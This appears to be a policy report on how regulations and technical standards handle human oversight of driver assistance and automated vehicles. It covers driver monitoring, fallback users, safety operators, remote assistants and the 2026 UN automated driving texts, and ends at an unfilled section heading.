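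China's standard covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-guided systems and sets requirements for functions, data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*. The training requirement is notable because the UN regulation only obliges manufacturers to offer free information. The driver remains responsible under both. The ministry gave the public one week in April to comment on the draft, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026).

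Meanwhile, the UN regulation has been changing quickly. A first series of amendments, binding since 26 September 2025 according to the United Nations (2025), lets a car start manoeuvres itself and lets manufacturers omit the hands-on requests (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the proposal). Governments adopted a second series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). It also allows these manoeuvres on roads other than motorways and during hands-free driving, and it strengthens the monitoring. When drivers may take their hands off the wheel, the car relies mainly on the camera to monitor them. The six-month period for objections to the second series was still open in early December.

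### The fallback user

A Level 3 user does not have to watch the road, so the car has to check whether the person could take over driving. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited the systems to traffic jams. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

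The user must stay in the seat with the belt fastened. In any 30-second period, the system must detect at least two signs that the user is available, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it can't, it warns the user immediately, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must prompt the user to take over.

This request is the *transition demand*. If the system knows the reason in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop on its own before that point. For something unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The sequence after the demand is as follows.

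1. The system goes on driving. It suspends whatever the user was doing on the car's own screens, a requirement that MarkLines reproduces in its copy of the regulation.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it intensifies the demand and adds vibration.
3. If the user has still not taken over, the system starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which slows the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on. It may not start this until at least ten seconds after the demand began, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

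The ten seconds are the minimum the car must allow. At 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum for the manoeuvre, it needs another nine seconds and 160 metres to stop. Regulation No. 185 has its own provisions for fallback users. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, asks regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who must supervise such systems.

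Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control in a simulator. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers take back control at 70 mph with no emergency. The median driver needed about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading. The slowest response took more than 25 seconds, by which time a car under Regulation No. 157 could have stopped. Some of the slow drivers may not have been hurrying, though, because they were under no time pressure.

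*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a review of 129 studies, supports that reading because it found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent. They took over more slowly when holding a device. The regulation covers the screens built into the car, but it can't ensure that a handheld phone is switched off or put down.

Takeover time also understates how long a person needs to regain control, because it ends when the person touches the controls. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in another simulator study that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before they steered steadily again. The time limits in Regulation No. 157 do not cover this period. Nearly all the evidence comes from volunteers who knew they were in an experiment and could guess that something would happen, so a commuter may well do worse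 after many uneventful trips.

### The safety operator

A test safety operator does a Level 2 driver's work with a less proven system for a whole working day. SAE published its guidance for these operators, J3018, in 2015 and revised it in 2020. It covers road tests of Level 3 to 5 prototypes with an "in-vehicle fallback test driver" on board. SAE left remote test drivers out of the 2020 text because too little was known about testing with them. BSI published its own guide, PAS 1884, in 2021.

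Both documents treat the operator as part of the trial's safety and a driving licence alone as too little preparation. The developer should select people who can stay attentive through long periods when nothing happens, teach them what the prototype cannot do, and have them practise taking over before they work in traffic. It should also plan shifts and breaks to limit fatigue. The documents are voluntary, so their advice on working hours does not by itself bind a company.

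The standard example of what can go wrong is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict her path correctly. The operator was looking at a phone until about one second before the impact. The board judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

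The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of adequate measures against the complacency that comes with automation. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but its managers rarely looked at the recordings. The company had also recently cut the crew from two people to one. The board also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

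A limit on shift length would not have helped, because the car had left the garage only 44 minutes earlier and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. A second person in the car, or a supervisor who checked the recordings each week, might have helped. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Only the operator faced criminal charges, although the board had also found fault with Uber.

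### Do eyes and hands measure oversight?

A live gaze monitor would have detected the Tempe operator looking at the phone, but drivers who look at the road and still fail to act are much harder to detect. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable system on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane, either a stationary vehicle or a bag of rubbish. The drivers knew that the system had limits and that they were responsible, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28 per cent) crashed while looking straight at the object. Some had apparently come to expect the car to deal with it. The kind of monitor that Regulation No. 171 requires could have rated these drivers as engaged until impact.

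People also learn how to stop the monitor's warnings. In a study published in 2024 by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 drivers used a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Most responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, which was enough to stop the warning from escalating. The institute concluded that reminders change behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed to turn that change into attentive driving. The sample was small and the car relied mainly on the steering wheel to detect inattention, but the findings are broadly consistent with earlier work. Mütze cites a study in which drivers accustomed to assistance were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually.

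ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) concludes that looking towards the road does not guarantee readiness to act. There is little disagreement about this, and UNECE itself states that the monitoring system is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

Defenders of gaze monitoring argue that a partial measure is worth having. A driver whose eyes are on a phone can't be supervising, and the link between long glances and crashes is one of the better established findings in the field. An approval authority can also test gaze by timing it, which it can't do with thought. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), from the European programme that rates new cars for safety, does roughly this by comparing when a driver's gaze shifts or eyes close with when the car warns. The monitor is also one safeguard among several. CLEPA, the association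 of European automotive suppliers, stresses that Regulation No. 171 also requires clear communication about the driver assistance system's limits, so that drivers do not rely on it too much.

This is a good defence of the camera but a weaker one of hands-free driving, where regulators rely on the camera to justify giving the driver less to do. When the UN working group discussed the second series of amendments in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the task force's chair replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, which did not answer the question. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but warned that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car might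 bring assistance too close to automation.

The working group's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations. When a serious crash happens with the system on, the manufacturer has to report it to the authority that approved the car, so some data should exist. But ETSC points out that the EU has no central agency to investigate these crashes, whereas manufacturers in the United States report to a single federal regulator.

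## What do technical standards require of people who support vehicles from a distance?

Unlike a driver in the seat, a remote assistant relies on screens and a network connection, so a standard for remote support has to cover cameras, delays and office work as well as attention. ISO 7856 covers the equipment in the most detail and includes tests for it, while British and American guides contain most of the advice about people. All of these documents are voluntary, and the ISO standard and its nearly finished companion apply only to slow vehicles.

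### How a shuttle asks for help

ISO 7856 applies to driverless Level 4 vehicles that carry passengers or goods on fixed routes at up to 32 km/h. It divides remote support into three functions, which start under different conditions.

*Remote monitoring* runs whenever the remote system is on. The control centre constantly receives and displays data about the vehicle, its surroundings, its passengers and the connection. The assistant looks at the data "as required", so nobody has to watch every vehicle all the time.

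*Remote assistance* starts when the vehicle sends a *request for information* and an assistant responds. The automated system stays active throughout. The assistant may tell it whether it is safe to proceed, report the colour of a traffic light or supply a new path round an obstacle. The session ends when the assistant has given the information, or when the connection or the vehicle fails.

*Remote driving* is for cases that advice cannot resolve. The vehicle sends a *request for driving*, or the assistant asks to hand over to a remote driver. The automated system goes into standby, and the vehicle must be stationary when remote driving starts and ends. ISO 7856 limits the speed to 6 km/h and the duration to 60 seconds, so the vehicle can travel about 100 metres at most. If the vehicle cannot determine which kind of help it needs, it requests assistance first.

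The simplest of the standard's six scenarios is a shuttle leaving a bus stop.

1. The shuttle pulls into the bay and stops, and passengers get on and off.
2. Its sensors can't check the area behind and around it well enough for a safe start, so it sends a request for information.
3. The assistant looks through extra cameras on the shuttle or at the roadside. If no vehicle is approaching too closely and nothing is in the way, the assistant advises the shuttle that it can start.
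4. The shuttle's controller combines this advice with its own sensor data and drives off.

Nothing has gone wrong in this example, and ISO 7856 calls four of its six scenarios "planned": the bus stop, a junction without traffic lights, and two versions of a junction with lights. A shuttle with ten such places on its route could request help ten times a lap on an ordinary day, so the assistant is a routine part of the service.

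The two unplanned scenarios are an obstacle in the vehicle's path and a sudden change in the weather. If fog stops the shuttle, a remote driver checks whether the cameras show enough of the road, then drives to the nearest shoulder or turnout. Given the limits on speed and time, that place has to be within about 100 metres.

ISO 7856, whose scenarios assume driving on the right, leaves out left turns across oncoming traffic, partly because they would put a high workload on the assistant. But the "low speed" in the standard's title refers only to the shuttle, so an assistant may still have to decide when a shuttle can cross a main road where other traffic is moving at the speed limit.

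### Delays, data and tests

The data ISO 7856 lists for the control centre include the vehicle's condition, the state of the automated system, and sound and video from the road and the passenger cabin. Roadside sensors and cameras may also supply data. The control centre sends back advice or driving commands. The standard does not specify the communication protocols, but it requires the clocks in the vehicle and the control centre to agree to within 0.05 seconds.

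The standard's requirements for the connection cover end-to-end delay, how often each kind of information updates, and a quantity called *distance error due to latency*. This is the largest difference between the actual distance from the shuttle to the fastest road user nearby and the distance that the remote person sees. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car approaching a stationary shuttle at 50 km/h is nearly three metres closer than it looks on the screen. The error grows with the speed of the traffic, so a connection that is good enough on a university campus may be inadequate beside a main road.

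Other clauses cover how assistants and remote drivers respond to requests, what their displays and controls must offer, how much the cameras must show, and which data the operator must store. During remote driving, the vehicle continuously checks the connection. If the connection no longer meets the requirements, the vehicle stops or reaches a minimal risk condition. Developers must also follow ISO's cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, but ISO 7856 only recommends functional safety methods, which limit the harm from malfunctions.

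The test procedures take up about 20 of the standard's 57 pages. Testers run the scenarios with other vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians as targets, and do separate tests for assistance and for remote driving. The test conditions have headings for the vehicle, the targets, the environment and the communication link, but none for the assistant or the number of vehicles that person is handling.

### Documents about the people

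ISO/TS 17691, the companion document on remote monitors and assistants, is still in development. ISO approved the committee draft for the next stage on 27 July 2026. The document will include principles for evaluating how well remote monitors and assistants work with the automation in a given environment. Its topics include handing work over, perceiving and acting from a distance, and looking after passengers.

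However, ISO limits the document to low-speed driving and leaves out training, licensing and fitness for work. ISO also leaves out remote drivers, for whom it would have to consider additional human requirements. A shuttle company that followed both ISO documents would know how good its video link had to be and what to expect of human attention, but not whom to hire or how to train them. Neither document covers robotaxis or motorway trucks, which drive too fast.

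ISO/PAS 26361 may fill part of this gap. Its title, as listed by DIN, refers to driving automation in general and does not mention low speed. In 2025 Siddartha Khastgir and Soyeon Kim of the University of Warwick pointed out that there was no agreed global standard for training, licensing or assessing remote operators, according to Future Transport-News' *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver*. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a UN working group has a proposal to cite the unfinished ISO document in its guidance.

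British guidance covers the people involved more fully. BSI has published two guides in its Flex series, which is meant for quick revision, and both are now in their second version. *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles* (Flex 1886) covers the equipment. It identifies the important parameters for each class of remote operation and recommends what information operators should have. Its subjects include perception, communication, vehicle control, safety and security.

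BSI's Flex 1887 gives guidance on selecting and training remote operators, assessing and maintaining their competence, and designing their workplace and workstations. Researchers at Coventry University (2024) were technical authors of the first version. BSI's *Human factors for remote operation of vehicles* states that this version dealt with operators who assist or take over the driving. The second version, BSI's *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles*, adds those who monitor. It is still a guide for development tests and advanced trials that prepare for early deployment, so a company with thousands of paid trips a day would have to judge for itself how much of the advice applies.

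In the United States, a consortium of developers has written the main guidance. AVSC (2023) explains how to set up remote assistance for driverless vehicles, gives examples of events that may lead a vehicle to request help, and makes suggestions on training. AVSC (2026), another best practice, published on 25 August, covers training, qualification, assessment and the human factors that affect performance. One of its stated aims is to increase public trust by standardising how companies communicate about their remote assistance programmes. This aim is reasonable, but a training guide can achieve it without improving how well remote assistants do their job.

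Standards leave much to the employer, as letters from two companies to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026 show. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, puts its assistants on 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row. It says it conforms to the 2023 AVSC best practice, so that document evidently permits 12-hour shifts. Aurora also trains assistants to manage fatigue, restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation at the desk, and tells assistants to leave their workstations during breaks. May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, asks assistants before each shift whether they are well rested and sober, and a site manager also assesses them.

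The table compares the documents. It omits ISO/PAS 26361 because ISO has announced its subject but no requirements. A dash marks a subject that a document's published scope doesn't mention.

| | ISO 7856 | ISO/TS 17691 (draft) | BSI Flex 1886 and 1887 | AVSC best practices, 2023 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role definition | Monitoring, assistance and brief remote driving | Monitor and assistant, but not remote driver | Monitoring, assistance and driving | Assistance, as advice without direct control |
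| Latency | Requirements on delay, update rate and distance error | – | Guidance on communication systems | – |
| Workload | Left turns left out, partly for this reason | Model of human capabilities and limits | Guidance on human factors | Guidance on human factors (2026) |
| Training | – | Excluded | Selection, training and assessment | Suggestions (2023); training and qualification (2026) |
| Workplace | Displays, controls, field of view and sound | – | Workplace and workstation design | – |
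| Records | Stored data for assistance and driving | – | – | – |
| Loss of connection | Vehicle stops if the link fails during remote driving | – | Guidance on communication systems | Relies on the vehicle's own ability to reach a safe state |

"Latency" can mean the delay of the communication link or the time from a vehicle's request until a person begins to deal with it. ISO 7856 has separate clauses for the two. May Mobility reports a link delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds between its vehicles and its assistance centre. The senator had asked about the wait for a person, and neither company gave a figure for that. For a passenger in a stopped car, this wait is likely to be far longer than the link delay, and it depends on staffing.

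A remote assistant's answer of "safe to proceed" may also be correct when the assistant presses the button but dangerously out of date two seconds later. May Mobility's system has controls to prevent it from executing expired instructions, and a standard could easily require such controls.

### Is the assistant part of the safety function?

In remote assistance as AVSC's 2023 document describes it, the vehicle collects data, a trigger leads it to request help, and the assistant responds. In the document's main example, construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive. The vehicle requests confirmation, the assistant looks at the camera images and approves, and the vehicle drives round the obstruction by itself. According to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote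 Driving*, this work is not considered safety-critical, because assistants are not supposed to notice a danger and intervene.

AVSC publishes a best practice only when all its members agree, according to SAE Update (2024), so a single company can block a demanding one. Aurora says it "led the charge" on defining remote assistance, and it now cites that definition in its own defence.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, called the document "both useful and timely" when it came out. He has since become its best-known critic. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* (April 2026), he wrote that the document needed a lot of work and that he strongly disagreed with the idea, apparently drawn from it, that assistants have no role in safety.

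Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* disputes AVSC's statement that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (the dynamic driving task). Its main argument is that a vehicle asks for help because it isn't sure enough to act alone, so a person whose answer changes what the vehicle does has contributed to the result. If no answer could change anything, there was no reason to ask. The paper also argues that recognising an object or the colour of a traffic light is part of the driving task, though not all of it. And some safety-critical work lies outside the driving task, such as finding out after a crash whether somebody is trapped under the car.

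Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* gives further examples, including interpreting a police officer's hand signals and deciding to enter the opposing lane to pass an obstruction. It also mentions a Waymo robotaxi that ran a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it a wrong instruction.

ISO 7856 supports Koopman here, although its terminology is close to AVSC's. It states that the assistant does not perform the driving task, but also that vehicles need remote support when they "cannot complete the DDT". At the bus stop, it relies on the assistant to check an area that the shuttle's sensors don't cover well enough. It is hard to see this check as anything but safety work, because if the assistant overlooks a cyclist there, the shuttle may not detect the cyclist either.

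Part of the dispute comes from two senses of "safety-critical". AVSC argues that an assistant has no duty to watch for danger, and Koopman agrees that this separates assistants from supervisors. But he argues that an assistant who answers a question has a duty to answer it with care. The definition from BSI (2023) is compatible with both points. BSI excludes the driving task, the fallback and "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance, but also describes assistance as supporting safety, comfort and the continuation of the trip.

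Koopman proposes to replace the choice between "driver" and "assistant" with six roles, each of which a person can perform on site or remotely.

| Role | What the person does | Remote example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the vehicle's motion | Steers over a data link |
| Supervisor | Watches all the time and intervenes even if the vehicle doesn't ask | Presses an emergency stop button |
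| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan when the vehicle asks | Says whether a traffic light is red |
| Responder | Works out what to do after an incident | Plans a way out for a stuck car, or talks to the police |
| Standby | Stays alert enough to take up another role in time | Waits for the next call in an operations centre |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses faults and keeps the equipment ready | Decides whether a malfunction warning should end the trip |

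A supervisor has to notice problems, whereas a decider relies on the vehicle to detect them. A decider becomes a responder when the vehicle is no longer requesting a specific decision and instead needs instructions on what to do. This can happen during a call, so a company that trains different people for the two roles needs a way to transfer the call.

AVSC's document already distinguishes remote driving, monitoring, dispatching and assistance, as well as dealing with customers, the authorities and other road users, so Koopman's list of jobs is less new than it may seem. Koopman adds that every role carries some responsibility for safety. This matters most for standby staff, whom the definitions of monitoring, assistance and driving leave out. They can reasonably be held responsible for staying alert, but the company decides how many of them there are. Like the SAE levels, though, the taxonomy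 contains no performance requirements, and Koopman offers it only as a starting point for a possible SAE standard.

Companies reply that the onboard system remains responsible for the driving. Aurora's remote assistants cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers a request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's system must also validate every suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it.

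This is a good answer to the worry that an assistant might be slow or unreachable, but a weaker one to the worry that the assistant might be wrong. In AVSC's construction example, the vehicle can still brake for a worker on the shoulder after the assistant has approved the path, because its sensors detect the worker. But if the vehicle needs an assistant to tell it whether a shape on a crossing is a person or a shadow, it has no better information with which to reject a wrong answer. Other sensors may help, though Koopman points out that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, did not stop one robotaxi from hitting a bus or another from hitting a utility pole. The senator also asked about any crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Aurora repeated that its assistants do not operate the trucks, and neither described such an event nor ruled one out.

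Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, considers who answers for a mistake more important than whether the remote person counts as a driver or has a steering wheel. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he rejects the claim that the car is responsible for its own driving, because a car is not a legal person and so cannot be legally responsible for anything. He would hold the manufacturer accountable, even when a remote assistant gave the bad advice, because the manufacturer's computer accepted it. A company that believes its onboard system is responsible for the driving should find this easy to accept. Koopman advises against placing the responsibility mainly on the assistants, who could be blamed for a system they don't control.

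The two sides are closer on practical matters. Koopman wants states to require training records, logs that identify the person involved in each session, and assistants who work where the law can be enforced against them. Aurora employs its assistants in Texas and Pennsylvania, trains and tests them, and links every recorded session to a user. Both want assistants to hold a driving licence, but Koopman would require a commercial licence for anyone who assists a heavy truck, while Aurora asks for an ordinary one.

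## How far do the United Nations vehicle regulations settle remote oversight?

The technical documents on remote assistants described so far are voluntary. UN vehicle regulations could make requirements for remote assistance binding, because in Europe, Japan and many other markets a manufacturer can't sell a vehicle that doesn't comply with them. In June 2026 governments agreed on the first two UN texts that cover automated driving systems in general, rather than one function such as lane keeping. These texts settle a good deal about the vehicle, the manufacturer and the person in the driver's seat, but according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the working group that drafted them lists remote assistance among the subjects it did not address.

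### Two texts with different legal effects

On 24 June 2026, WP.29's committees adopted UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 under the 1998 agreement. Their safety provisions are largely the same, but No. 185 adds type-approval procedures, which the United States and some other parties to the 1998 agreement don't use. GlobalAutoRegs reports 92 accompanying amendments that adapt older UN regulations to automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel.

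| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Vehicles | Cars, buses, vans, trucks and light four-wheelers | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| Status in early December 2026 | Open to objections until 30 January 2027 | Established, but without effect in a country until that country acts |
| What a country must do | Recognise approvals from other countries that apply it, unless it has opted out | Start its own rule-making process, or explain in writing why it can't adopt the text |
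| Large markets outside the agreement | United States, China, Canada | None of these |

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, as depositary of the 1958 agreement, sent the parties a notice that still refers to the text as a draft regulation. According to United Nations (2026), the parties have six months from that date to object. If more than one fifth of them do, the regulation fails. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force on the day the period ends. Parties that objected are then not bound by it, and a party that accepts it may still decline to start applying it on that day.

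The UN took about a month to send the notice that started the six-month objection period, so the regulation could not enter into force as early as some outlets reported in June. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* and Autonomous Vehicle International all said it would probably do so in about a month. A blocking minority looks unlikely, since the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom all support the text.

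Once No. 185 applies, an authority in the Netherlands could approve a type of driverless shuttle, and the other countries that apply the regulation would have to recognise the certificate. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether authorities that only receive a certificate must also meet the regulation's competence requirements. The British representative answered that the requirements apply only to the granting authority, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country may therefore have to accept a vehicle whose safety case nobody in its own administration is qualified to judge. The working group has listed the mutual recognition provisions for review.

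The GTR requires a country to consider the text, but not to adopt it. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, says each party is expected to begin incorporating some or all of a new GTR into its own rules. A party that finds it can't do so tells WP.29 why in writing. Countries may also set stricter rules. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says the United States will "almost certainly" not copy the text into its regulations, because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective and the GTR is mostly neither.

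A GTR can take years to influence national rules. MEMA (2026), the American association of vehicle suppliers, cites a US rule of December 2024 that adopted performance concepts from GTR No. 20, on electric vehicle safety, which WP.29 had established in 2018. China may move faster with GTR No. 26. Its representative told the UN working party in January that the country was basing its national regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions.

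### What the texts require for the person in the vehicle

Most UN vehicle regulations set a test and a threshold. The Japanese co-chair of the working group explained to WP.29 in March that the new texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its reporting once vehicles are on the road. The general benchmark is that the system must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and technology firms in the United States, objects that nobody can yet measure this.

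The texts divide automated features into ADSF-1, which relies on a human fallback user, and ADSF-2, which doesn't, even if people are in the vehicle. This division roughly follows the line between SAE Levels 3 and 4, but without the numbers, which readers tend to misunderstand. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposes to clarify that both types must aim to stop in a safe place, in compliance with traffic rules, after the vehicle leaves its operational design domain.

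For ADSF-1 features, the draft that NHTSA published in January required the system to assess continuously whether the fallback user is "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supports this requirement but says the draft defines neither term clearly enough. It takes "awake" to mean not asleep, and "correctly seated" to mean not reclined or too far from the controls. It also notes that cameras perform unevenly in different light and with some eyewear, and that several US states restrict the use of biometric data. UN Regulation No. 157 is more specific, requiring two signs of availability in any 30 seconds. The changes to the draft between January and the vote were mostly to wording and numbering, so they are unlikely to have resolved the alliance's objection.

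The user also needs enough information to take over. ETSC, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed guidance that the vehicle should present this information continuously, for example through ambient lighting, warning lamps or a change in dashboard colour.

A separate provision on where the user is looking refers to "the driving task relevant area". A proposal that the working group accepted this spring lists its zones as the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument cluster. Depending on the feature and the situation, a look at one zone may be enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For Level 2 systems, Regulation No. 171 excludes the instrument panel. The difference is reasonable because someone about to take over may need to check the speed, whereas someone supervising should be watching the road. But a carmaker that offers both kinds of system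 in one car will need two definitions of where the user should look.

The European Commission's proposals for the guidance set no minimum number of people that a manufacturer must test. In one proposal, the Commission removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the explanation of what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response. In another, it asks for test users who resemble the expected customers, so not only engineers, and encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants. The number matters because the danger comes from the people who respond most slowly. If one driver in 26 responds as slowly as the slowest of the 26 in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, a test with ten drivers has about a two-in-three chance of including nobody that slow.

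### What the manufacturer must show

The *safety management system* covers how a company runs its safety work, from development until after the vehicles are in service, and includes periodic internal and external audits. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation finds this part of the GTR too prescriptive in some places and too vague in others. The draft doesn't specify how often audits take place or what qualifications auditors need, but its simulation rules cover the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools, which the alliance thinks goes too far. It is odd to regulate the qualifications of these staff while leaving remote assistance, where staff deal with vehicles in real traffic, for later.

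The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. An assessor reviews it and may run tests to confirm parts of it. After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports serious occurrences to the authorities. The vehicle must store data about what the automated system did.

The reporting thresholds reflect the focus on the vehicle. In the January draft they included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The alliance considers both too broad, because a person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured. But they may be too narrow for remote support. An authority could learn something about the operations centre when a passenger waits forty minutes for an assistant, or when an assistant wrongly approves a manoeuvre that happens to cause no harm, yet neither event would clearly meet either threshold.

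### Nineteen mentions and one definition

In late April 2026, two months before the vote, WMG, the University of Warwick department where Siddartha Khastgir leads research on safe autonomy, asked the working group to address remote support in the next version. WMG counted 19 references to something "remote" in the definitions, requirements and annexes of the draft of No. 185, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft defines only one of these terms, "remote termination". WMG asked the UN to define the types of remote support, distinguish between monitoring, assistance and intervention, and state which of them the regulation covers.

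The group considered defining other terms but had not reached consensus on them, according to an early version of the guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists proposals from April 2025 to define "remote user" and additional user roles. In December, SAE and Australia each submitted a proposal on remote termination, the only subject that was eventually defined.

The missing definitions matter because manufacturers can use remote staff to meet the regulation's requirements. For example, an automated vehicle must have a strategy for detecting and following the instructions of a police officer or another "road safety agent", who might tell it to pull over, give way or avoid a certain road. If the vehicle has a fallback user, that person can take over. If not, guidance proposed by the United Kingdom would let the manufacturer rely on remote intervention, or allow the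 officer to drive the vehicle. The regulation doesn't define what the remote staff do or how soon they must answer the officer.

The *guidance and interpretation document*, which is meant to help with such questions, explains the two regulations paragraph by paragraph and gives examples, without creating obligations. A revised proposal reported by UNECE would remove the admission that the group had not agreed and explain instead that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were never meant to differ. Both terms cover cases in which the automated system needs support for "tactical functions" while still performing the entire dynamic driving task.

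That wording brings back the dispute between Koopman and AVSC. SAE J3016 counts tactical functions, such as deciding when to change lanes, as part of the driving task, so a system that needs support with them is getting help with part of a task it is said to perform entirely. The wording is defensible, because a system can take advice and still do all the driving, but it leaves unclear who is at fault when the advice is wrong. SAE's proposed guidance on crashes during approval testing has a similar problem. It would require the manufacturer to address the causes of any collision in which the automated system played a role, but it is unclear whether a system plays a role when it acts on a person's bad advice.

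For readers who want more, the proposal notes that the area is still developing and refers to four other documents:

- SAE J3016, in its 2021 edition
- the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426
- AVSC's best practice on remote assistance, of November 2023
- ISO/PAS 26361, which is still in preparation

Of the four references, only the EU regulation is law, and only in the EU. Of the other three, only ISO/PAS 26361 is meant to set performance requirements, and it doesn't exist yet. The 2021 edition of J3016 may soon be out of date, because "SAE J3016-2026" is on the agenda for the working group's next meeting. An authority that follows all four references would learn roughly what a remote assistant is, but much less about how well one must perform.

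### Can the safety case fill the gap?

A defender of the UN approach could reply that the regulation doesn't need separate rules for remote staff. If a vehicle depends on a remote assistant to be safe, the manufacturer would struggle to show that it is free from unreasonable risk without explaining how the assistance works, and the assessor can demand evidence. A general duty also suits a field in which companies organise remote assistance differently. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Khastgir himself welcomed the safety case and the continuous learning from deployments as key features of the regulation.

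A thorough assessor could use the safety case to ask about staffing, training and link delays, and could refuse approval if the answers were poor. But the regulation doesn't require these questions, and a less thorough assessor might not ask them. Under mutual recognition, a certificate from either assessor is valid in every country that applies No. 185, and a manufacturer can choose where to apply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation claims that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages. The Alliance represents manufacturers, so it has an interest in lighter review, but it is also well placed to know what assessors ask.

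Outsiders would have trouble noticing a weak assessment. AAMVA (2026), whose members run driver licensing and vehicle registration in North America, praised the GTR's safety case but asked NHTSA to add independent third-party review and public summaries. Without a summary, a city official could know that a shuttle has UN approval but not whether anyone examined the remote operation that answers its calls.

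Another problem is that the UN texts put the duty on the manufacturer. This makes sense for a robotaxi company that builds its own system and runs its own operations centre. But a manufacturer that sells shuttles to a bus company may describe an excellent remote assistance desk in its safety case, while the bus company hires the assistants and decides how many work each shift. The manufacturer could write staffing conditions into the sales contract, and its monitoring after approval might show whether the bus company meets them. If the bus company doesn't, the authority that approves vehicles has no direct power over it.

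### The guidance document and the second phase

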